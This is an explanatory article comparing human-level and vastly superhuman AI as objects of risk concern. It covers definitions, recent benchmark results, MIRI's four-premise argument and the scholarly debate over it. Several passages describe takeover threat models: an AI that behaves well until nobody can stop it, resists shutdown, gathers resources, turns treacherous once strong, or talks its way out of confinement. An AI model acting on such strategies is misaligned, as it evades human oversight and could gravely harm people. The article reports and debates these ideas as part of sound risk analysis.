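# Human-level AI and vastly superhuman AI as the object of AI risk concern

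## What do "human-level AI" and "vastly superhuman AI" mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do, about as well as a competent or expert person. Vastly superhuman AI, or superintelligence, greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. People debating AI's economic effects and whether it could cause a catastrophe often switch between the two ideas without noticing. An economist who asks what happens to wages once software can do an accountant's job is usually thinking of human-level AI, while someone who fears human extinction is more often thinking of superintelligence.

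Three other terms come up often in that debate. An AI is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. None of these implies the others. A misaligned system may be too weak to take over, and an intelligence explosion could in principle produce a system that does what its developers intend.

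### The main definitions

The most common name for AI as general as a human mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term is loosely defined. In *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023) remarked that a hundred AI experts would probably give a hundred related but different definitions. They classified AI systems by generality and performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance is measured in percentiles of skilled adults: a Competent system reaches at least the 50th, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms every human. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists can, is Superhuman but narrow. A general system at that level would be an artificial superintelligence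 (ASI).

The word "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. For programming, it would be people who can program, and the median programmer is far better at it than the median person. The general column covers non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and a system has to reach the threshold on most of them. Morris and colleagues did not specify how many tasks count as "most", or from what list. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five grades of it, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters.

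Even so, the grid shows how widely definitions of "AGI" can differ. The AI researcher Shane Legg described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which corresponds to the Competent level. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to Virtuoso. Nearly half of skilled adults fall between those two thresholds. "Human-level AI", as defined at the start, covers roughly the Competent and Expert levels.

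The standard reference for superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, sets the threshold for this form at performance that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as humans can do things that no other animal can.

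*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the differences between the three forms with the task of finding a fact on the internet quickly. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten. Bostrom thought that the forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually develop the others, so all three could do the same tasks in the long run.

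The most widely circulated recent wording, in the text accompanying the *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, launched the statement in October 2025 to call for a prohibition on developing such systems.

| Term | Compared with | Margin | Range of tasks |
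|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Skilled adults | At least the 50th percentile | Most non-physical tasks |
| Expert AGI (same) | Skilled adults | At least the 90th percentile | Most non-physical tasks |
| Virtuoso AGI (same) | Skilled adults | At least the 99th percentile | Most non-physical tasks |
| ASI (same) | Every human | Any margin | Most non-physical tasks, perhaps some that no human can do |
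| Superintelligence (*Statement on Superintelligence*) | All humans | Significant | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Human cognitive performance | Great | Virtually all domains of interest |

As the margin column shows, the definitions differ in how far an AI must surpass humans. An AI slightly better than the best mathematician at mathematics, slightly better than the best litigator at litigation, and so on across other fields would count as ASI on the DeepMind grid, but not clearly under the other two definitions. A chess program that wins 55 games in 100 against the world champion and one that never loses are both stronger than the champion, but for most purposes they are very different opponents. Vastly superhuman AI would surpass humans by a margin like the second program's at nearly everything.

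### A person, the best experts, or an institution

"Better than humans" can mean better than a typical person, better than the best expert in each field, or better than humanity's institutions, with all their people and equipment working together. Writers on AI often switch between these comparisons within a paragraph, even though a system can do well on one and badly on another.

An AI might handle any desk task about as well as a typical office worker, including reading drawings, filling in spreadsheets, drafting letters and following technical instructions. It would then pass the comparison with a typical person. To pass the comparison with the best experts at designing a new airliner and getting it certified, it would have to match the leading aerodynamicist, metallurgist and flight-control software specialist all at once, which no human does. Dario Amodei's phrase "powerful AI" refers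 to something near this level. But even the leading aerodynamicist cannot design an airliner alone. A manufacturer can, because it has thousands of engineers with different specialities, suppliers who know things it doesn't, decades of records of what broke and why, test pilots, and a regulator looking for mistakes. A single copy of the office-worker AI could not match the manufacturer.

Bostrom counted organisations of this kind as collective intelligences. Pollock's *Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes him as allowing that one with enough collective intelligence would be a collective superintelligence, though not necessarily a good or wise one. But some problems do not break into parts, and adding people to them helps little. Institutions are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target.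 An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than any individual guarding their own gum; whatever extra intelligence the company has went into its procedures months or years before. So an AI could outperform an institution at reacting within a minute but do much worse on a ten-year project.

A single instance of the office-worker AI fails, but a developer could run a great many instances, and the fair comparison would then be between two organisations. Whether many copies of a mediocre worker could do the work of an aircraft manufacturer depends on how well they divide the work and whether they can acquire the specialist knowledge that none of them started with.

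Some published definitions do not make clear whether they compare AI with individual humans or with groups. Morris and colleagues mean individuals, since their top level is performance that no human can match. The phrase "all humans" in *Statement on Superintelligence* could mean each human individually or all of them together, which would be a much higher bar. Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence seems to include institutions in the comparison, since a large company or a scientific field is a current cognitive system in his sense.

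### Uneven capabilities

Human abilities are correlated, so strong performance on one task is decent evidence about many others. For example, a person who can prove new theorems can almost always count the coffee mugs in a photograph. AI abilities are correlated differently, and one system may be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Researchers call this a "jagged" profile or frontier.

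The unevenness makes it doubtful that AI will ever be simply human-level, because the dates on which it first matches a competent person at different cognitive tasks are spread over decades. Computers beat the best chess players in the 1990s and still lose to people at other tasks. If "human-level" means human performance at everything, then by the time a system qualifies, it will have been superhuman at the early tasks for years, and only its worst ability will be at human level. If the term requires human performance at only most tasks, as Morris and colleagues in effect propose, critics will correctly point to things that a ten-year-old does better.

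Breadth also makes "human-level" hard to define. A system that matched the median member of every profession would be unremarkable in any one of them, but no human is at once a competent lawyer, physician, programmer and translator from forty languages. Two AI researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they were general in this way. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth has to come with adequate performance, and rated that year's chatbots "Emerging", one level below "Competent".

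Averaging scores across abilities does not remove the problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the human standard at a well-educated adult and scores AI systems over ten cognitive domains taken from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. These averages conceal large differences between domains. GPT-5 did well in domains that depend on knowledge but had a severe deficit in storing long-term memories.

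"Human-level" is therefore best understood as a broad range of abilities. It is still distinct from vastly superhuman AI, because a system that greatly exceeds everyone at virtually everything has few weaknesses over which people could dispute its level. Within the human-level range, two systems with the same overall rating may pose quite different dangers. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

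### Where the newest models stand

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the high end of the profile. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Few mathematicians could do well across such a set, so the relevant comparison on this narrow kind of work is already with the best experts.

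ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of 37 percentage points comes from the harness, though the two best scores also used different reasoning settings. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for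 comparing Astra with people, who do not have to write down everything they want to remember.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed each level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. The result therefore compares Astra with a typical person, not with experts or institutions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's scores for it as 70.3% and 100.0%.

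A week later, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 prompts that people find straightforward, in families of four close variants. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. The researchers picked prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, so the results help identify models' weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, most people would find it very odd if someone who could solve Tier 4 problems misread a neon sign one time in ten.

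Results on professional tasks are harder to interpret without human scores for comparison. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis built 200 tasks that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours, such as checking the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building against one another and presenting the inconsistencies. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements by weight, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026). On GDPx, a benchmark of expert tasks in fields such as chip design and finance, the best model had reached 12% when Kan, Megalaa and Patel presented the benchmark in *GDPx* (2026) at the start of November. Unless specialists take the same tests under the same marking scheme, nobody can tell how many of the points the models missed a human would have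 earned. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests across the field lack robust comparisons with human performance and cover only part of human cognition.

The clearest gap is in physical tasks. In late November, Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first and played a toy piano without trouble. But *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and that the nine models together racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Most of the definitions above concern cognitive work, so a system could meet them, even the ones for superintelligence, and still be unable to do laundry.

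## Why do many people locate the main danger far above human level?

Most versions of the argument rest on four premises:

1. AI can become far more capable than any human.
2. AI will not stay near human level for long.
3. A system that far ahead could overpower humanity.
4. Today's methods for making AI safe would fail on such a system, and humanity would not get a second attempt.

Suppose a bank lets an AI run its payment systems, and training has given the AI a goal nobody intended, such as moving as much money as possible through accounts it controls. If the AI is about as capable as a good banker, it may steal a great deal, but auditors have caught good bankers before, and the developer can work out what went wrong and train a better version. An AI far more capable than the auditors, the developer and the police can behave perfectly until nobody can stop it or train a better version.

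*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, defends all four premises. Its argument that AI can far surpass humans is mostly about hardware and evolution. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI expects AI to pass human level quickly, partly because it did so at the board game Go and partly because AI can help to improve AI.

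In the essay, MIRI also argues that a superintelligence would have goals, because long, difficult projects keep going wrong and only something that keeps changing its plans to reach the same end will finish them. Developers who want AI for such projects will therefore build goal-directed AI, whether or not they think of it that way. In MIRI's view, training shapes how an AI behaves when observed but does not reliably determine its goals. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces without hostility, because doing so helps it win. MIRI argues that an AI with an unintended goal would likewise tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and while still running.

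MIRI calls the last part of the argument the "first critical try". Developers currently get AI to behave by letting it fail, seeing how it failed and adjusting the training, which works as long as they survive the failures. Tests on weaker systems may not help much. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse high office. MIRI's leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and they want a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence.

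### If one premise is false

If AI cannot go far beyond human ability, the bank's AI will never be more than a brilliant banker. The developer could still run a million copies, and a million brilliant, dishonest bankers might well cause a catastrophe. But that danger would come from human-level AI, so there would be no reason to locate the main danger any higher.

If AI spends decades near human level before going far beyond it, superintelligence would still be just as dangerous when it arrived. But researchers would by then have decades of experience with fairly similar systems, and perhaps help from them. The dangers of human-level AI would also come first, so they might deserve most of the attention now.

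If a superintelligence could not overpower humanity, a misaligned one would resemble a crime wave or a very bad industrial accident. The claim that there is no second attempt at alignment would also no longer hold, because it assumes that the first failure is fatal.

Finally, if existing safety methods work on superintelligence, or if developers can recover from their early mistakes, AI takeover becomes much less likely. A superintelligence that reliably does what its developers intend could still be very dangerous if they want to rule the world. In that case, the main danger might still lie far above human level, but it would come from the people directing the AI.

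The argument needs all four premises. Someone who gives each a probability of 80%, and treats them as independent, should give all four together a probability of about 41%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each premise more than 97%. The premises are not independent, since an AI that goes further beyond human ability is also more likely to be able to overpower humanity, so multiplying the probabilities understates the argument's strength. Even so, a probability of 90% requires great confidence in several claims about systems that nobody has built.

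### Professors, janitors and chimpanzees

People's views on whether a superintelligence could plausibly overpower humanity depend on the difference in intelligence they picture. If they picture an everyday difference, such as the one between a physics professor and a janitor, a superintelligence sounds like an extremely good professor. The danger then seems implausible, because extremely good professors do not run the world.

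Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, thinks this is the wrong scale. The professor and the janitor have nearly identical brains, and both learned to speak without formal lessons. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates his point that, on measures such as number of neurons or the evolutionary work required, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial next to the immense gap between mice and chimpanzees. The better comparison is therefore between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky used it in 2017 to argue against the AI researcher François Chollet. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a blog post about that exchange, says the comparison appeals because humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and control their future.

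In a discussion of Yudkowsky's diagram on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon distinguished the effort it takes to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. Einstein and the janitor are clearly close together in design effort, but they may be far apart in accomplishment, since Einstein could solve many problems that the janitor could not. Yudkowsky conceded that his picture was less obvious on the second measure, but he thought that people's jobs exaggerate the difference. He suggested that if a virus killed enough of the cleverest people, some of those who would have managed a McDonald's would grow up to be physicists instead. He is probably right, but a takeover would depend on what an AI can accomplish, and his diagram is least secure on that measure.

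Vinding (2020) gives the most developed criticism of the comparison in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He traces human dominance to two steps: symbolic language, and technology that each generation improves and passes on. He thinks neither step can happen again, because each took humanity from nothing to something. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas a better physics would only improve on the existing one. Both steps were also largely cultural. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn science as people today, but nobody around them could teach it. If human power comes from many brains exchanging information over thousands of years, a single machine with a better brain need not gain power on a similar scale.

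This is a strong objection to reading the comparison as a fact about individual brains. But a modest difference in brains still determined which species could join the process that gave humans their lead. A chimpanzee raised among people does not learn physics. Vinding may be right that no further step of that kind exists, but our inability to name one is weak evidence, since a chimpanzee could not have named language as the thing it lacked. An AI might not need a further step anyway. If AIs could copy learned skills directly from one to another, they would have a much faster version of the process that humans used.

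Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson on whether a superintelligence would be incomprehensible. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and already know a lot about minds in general. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had earlier debated on an email list whether humans could understand beings as far above them as they are above other animals. Hanson's point weakens the more mystical descriptions of superintelligence, but not the claim that it could overpower people, since a beginner who knows all the rules of chess still loses to a grandmaster.

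The comparison also assumes a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. AI's uneven capabilities don't fit such a ranking well. An AI could be as far above humans in mathematics as humans are above chimpanzees and still be bad at running a factory. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this objection on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* they accept that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, but point out that humans still outclass chimpanzees. A companion page, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, adds that over thirty years humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. These examples show that large general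 advantages exist, but not that AI will have one in the abilities a takeover would require.

The starting positions are also very different. Humans will build AI, choose its training and at first control its electricity supply, and they may have other AIs on their side. Chimpanzees had no such advantages over humans. The comparison does show that a large enough cognitive advantage can give one species complete power over another, even if it is physically weaker and bears the other no ill will. For example, people clear forests where chimpanzees live because they want the timber or the land. The comparison does not show how large the advantage must be, or how long it would take to lead to control.

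MIRI also makes a more direct argument that doesn't involve chimpanzees. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But it argues that fast thinkers would plan their few experiments as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and would prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which can act and reproduce quickly. The argument depends on how much this would shorten the work, and MIRI gives no estimate. If a new weapon needs twenty rounds of testing and each round takes a month, the scientists need nearly two years however fast they think, and somebody may notice the work in that time.

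### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to "superintelligence"

The focus on machines far above human level is older than most AI research. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He was hopeful about this, and his first sentence says that human survival depends on building the machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

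The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge treated Good's proviso as the main problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He thought that if machines could equal humans at all, more intelligent ones would follow shortly, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also doubted that confinement would work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to let the prisoner escape.

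Vinge called this kind of mind, which Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, "weak superhumanity". He expected strong superhumanity to be profoundly different, and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight. MIRI's nation of scientists is superhuman mainly in Vinge's weak sense, which is why MIRI presents it as a minimum.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how an intelligence explosion would go, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it outran everyone else. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But its tools did not let it outrun everyone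 else, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky thought the difference was how strongly an improvement feeds back into the ability to make further improvements, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson agreed that humans displaced chimpanzees, but he saw this as one of a series of transitions that included farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming. He thought the later transitions were less lopsided mainly because people had become better at copying one another. If Hanson is right, AI as a whole could end up far above human level without any single system getting far ahead of its rivals.

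The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the collected debate on Econlib (2013), was surprised that Hanson accepted the idea of superintelligence at all. He argued that clever people who study intelligence do not become cleverer, and that real-world self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Readers replied that people cannot edit their own brains, and that a process can reach a very high level before it levels off. Both replies seem right but limited to methodical sceptics and enthusiasts alike, because they remove Caplan's reason for confidence without showing where the levelling off would happen.

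Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider audience and gave two of them names that are still in use. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, and a "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that cooperated while weak stops cooperating because it has become strong.

The vocabulary changed around 2020. That year, Ajeya Cotra's draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecast the arrival of "transformative AI". The organisation defined this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters using this definition did not have to say how intelligent the AI would be, and large numbers of human-level systems could meet it. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that also refers only to "AI", without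 specifying how capable it would be.

OpenAI was still using the term "superintelligence" in July 2023, when it set up a team to align superintelligent AI and admitted that current techniques would not scale that far. It disbanded the team ten months later. Superintelligence became central to the debate again in 2025, with the publication of *The Problem*, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

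By September 2026 some people inside the leading companies were describing the danger in the same way. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought present chatbots posed a low extinction risk, but worried that AI that improves itself would lead to superintelligence. The article groups him with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but their quoted warnings are less tied to a particular level of capability. Hinton also suggested 10% and mentioned engineered viruses and cyberattacks, while Bengio mentioned models that could evade human control. An AI might do any of these things without greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly everything.

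### How common the view is

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) counts the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series often about science and technology. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into reasoning chains, each a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third model reconciled the results. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then had the models group chains with the same causal story.

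The most common pessimistic story was that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans and eliminates them. Twelve speakers gave it, in 14 chains. That is only about an eighth of the roughly 115 pessimistic chains in the catalogue. Several other stories also depend on AI that is superhuman or improves itself:

- self-improving AI escapes human control (10 chains)
- superhuman AI arrives before adequate safeguards (9)
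- the gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable (6)
- alien AI minds defy human understanding (5)
- a failure with superintelligence allows no second chance (3)

Adding these brings the total to 47, or about two in five, though which stories belong on the list is a matter of judgement. Many of the rest concern dictators, malicious users, technology in general advancing beyond human control, or people becoming obsolete. Fear of superintelligence is thus the most common form of pessimism on the podcast, but it probably doesn't account for most of it.

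These numbers describe the guests one host invited, and some guests appear more than once. The models also had to fill in unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against summaries the models had written, so the test would not reveal mistakes in the summaries.

The optimists' arguments can be matched, roughly, to the premises they dispute:

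| What the argument disputes | Optimistic argument | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the danger is near | There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 10 |
| That AI would pass human level quickly | Computing infrastructure takes years to build | 2 | 2 |
| That AI could overpower humanity | Rival AIs would hold one another in check | 3 | 2 |
| That AI would have dangerous goals | AI did not evolve, so it lacks a drive to dominate | 6 | 5 |
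| That safety methods would fail | Human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk | 4 | 4 |
| That there is no second attempt | Gradual development lets people add controls at each stage | 2 | 2 |

The most common objection is mainly about timing. Someone could accept all four premises and still think superintelligence is a long way off, so this objection is more a reason to worry later than to reject the argument.

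Koçak and colleagues also compared individual speakers. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and probably the best-known dissenter, expects AI to improve gradually and defences to improve with it. He argues that if someone builds an AI that is good at manipulating people, its targets will have AI assistants at least as smart, which will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more, and a single failure could be final. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AIs could contain the damage when another fails.

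## How much room is there above human ability?

The argument that the main danger lies far above human level assumes that AI can become far more capable than any human. Machines already are at some tasks, such as arithmetic. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), point out that NASA still employed people as "computers" in the 1960s, whereas a ten-dollar calculator can now do sums beyond anyone on earth. Other tasks leave no room to surpass people. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against them. The dispute is about the abilities an AI would need for a takeover, such as science, strategy and persuasion, because nobody knows how close people already are to the best possible performance in them.

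### Brains and computers

Evolution produced the human brain under constraints that AI developers do not face. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and evolution cannot plan ahead, so it keeps whatever works at each step and never starts again with a better design. *Human-level is not the limit*, an explainer from the volunteer-run website AISafety.info, describes humans as just the first generally intelligent system that worked, and says there is no reason to expect the first one to be close to the best. MIRI gives the example of mental arithmetic, a basic scientific skill that people are very bad at because evolution never selected for it.

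Computers can also have far more memory than people. A person can hold only a few items in mind at once, so a lawyer comparing two long contracts has to keep looking back at them. MIRI expects advanced AI to far exceed people in working memory as well as speed.

Copying may matter more than either. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its best one has to wait many years for somebody to learn the job. A developer can copy a trained AI as easily as any other file, and the computers that trained it can run many copies at once. Because the copies share the same structure, what one learns could in principle pass straight to the others. In present systems, though, what a copy learns on a job tends to be lost unless the developer uses it to train a later version.

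Finally, an AI can be as large as a warehouse. According to *Human-level is not the limit*, most estimates put the brain's computing power well below a current data centre's, though nobody knows the true figure. The brain's great advantage is that it runs on about twenty watts. MIRI accepts that computers are currently far less energy-efficient, and Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will ever be much more efficient than people, if it is more efficient at all.

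Given all this, it would be very surprising if the human brain were anywhere near the physical limit. But these are facts about machinery, and better machinery does not always produce much better results.

### Why a faster mind is not a proportionally better one

MIRI's figure of ten million compares the speed of a transistor with that of a neuron, but a neuron does more work. It combines signals from thousands of other neurons. A computer needs thousands of arithmetic operations to imitate that, and each operation uses many transistors. The brain also has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time. *Human-level is not the limit* notes that a computer would need a million times as much computing power to do a brain's work in a millionth of the time. A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose, roughly, between running a few fast copies and many slow ones.

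Even if a mind could easily be made faster, experiments and other delays would still hold it back, as MIRI accepts. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, perhaps for a chemical reaction, a delivery or a committee's decision. Thinking a thousand times faster would make the project about ten times faster, and thinking a million times faster would add hardly anything to that.

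Data can be a limit too. Barak and Edelman point to "scaling laws", the regular relationships researchers have found between an AI's performance and the amounts of data and computing power used to train it. If these relationships set hard limits, an AI could not get around them by rewriting its own code. It would have to acquire more chips or collect more data, and both take time in the physical world.

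However, more intelligence can sometimes reduce the need for physical work. AlphaFold predicts protein structures that laboratories would otherwise have to determine by experiment. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes another example. A human forecaster usually has to wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, but developers of forecasting AI can wipe a system's memory, give it a snapshot of past data and see at once how a change in its instructions would have altered its forecast. This method only works for events that the underlying model did not learn about in training, but it reduces months of waiting to an afternoon's work. How well it would work in biology or engineering depends on how much of the answer is already in existing records.

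### The case that the room is small where it matters

The best-known argument for a low ceiling comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They complain that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took forty years to raise productivity in factories, because owners had to rebuild them around it.

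Narayanan and Kapoor think that human ability includes the tools people use. Like Vinding, they attribute human power to accumulated tools and knowledge, which would make people today seem superintelligent to their ancestors. They regard AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

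Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some uncertainty remains no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. The best possible forecaster of a fair coin is right half the time. They think several important tasks are partly like this, and that trained people already perform close to the limit. They consider games such as chess misleading because these games contain no such uncertainty and reward speed in a way that the real world rarely does.

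The argument about tools is almost true by definition, because people who may hand a whole task to an AI can hardly do worse than the AI alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask why they should bother to state a view that is almost tautological, and answer that it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview, which also seems tautological to those who hold it. The important practical question is how much the human contributes. In chess, teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone, until the programs became so strong that the people were no longer needed. The comparison also assumes that the AI is working for the people who use it, which would not be true in a takeover.

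Barak and Edelman's version is more detailed and concedes more to the other side. They accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they deny that it would dominate. Many jobs, such as designing a bridge or writing software, result in a product that others can judge as soon as it is finished. But nobody can judge a ten-year strategy for a company or a country with confidence until someone has carried it out, and taking over the world is also a long-term project. An AI attempting it would face people who have excellent AI systems of their own for engineering, programming and hacking, so to win, it would need to be much better than those people at long-term planning.

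Barak and Edelman think that extra intelligence adds little over long horizons. Forecasts of a complicated system get less accurate further into the future, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. A supercomputer is very useful for predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day six months away the seasonal average is about as good. They imagine two rival firms, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI, and see no strong reason to expect the all-AI firm to win.

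Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees, 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.6 for mayors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average. But the executives' scores rise with the size of their firms, from 0.4 in the smallest group, which is some evidence against their argument. The figures also show only who gets these jobs, which depends on ambition, contacts and charm as well, and not how a company would do under someone far outside the human range.

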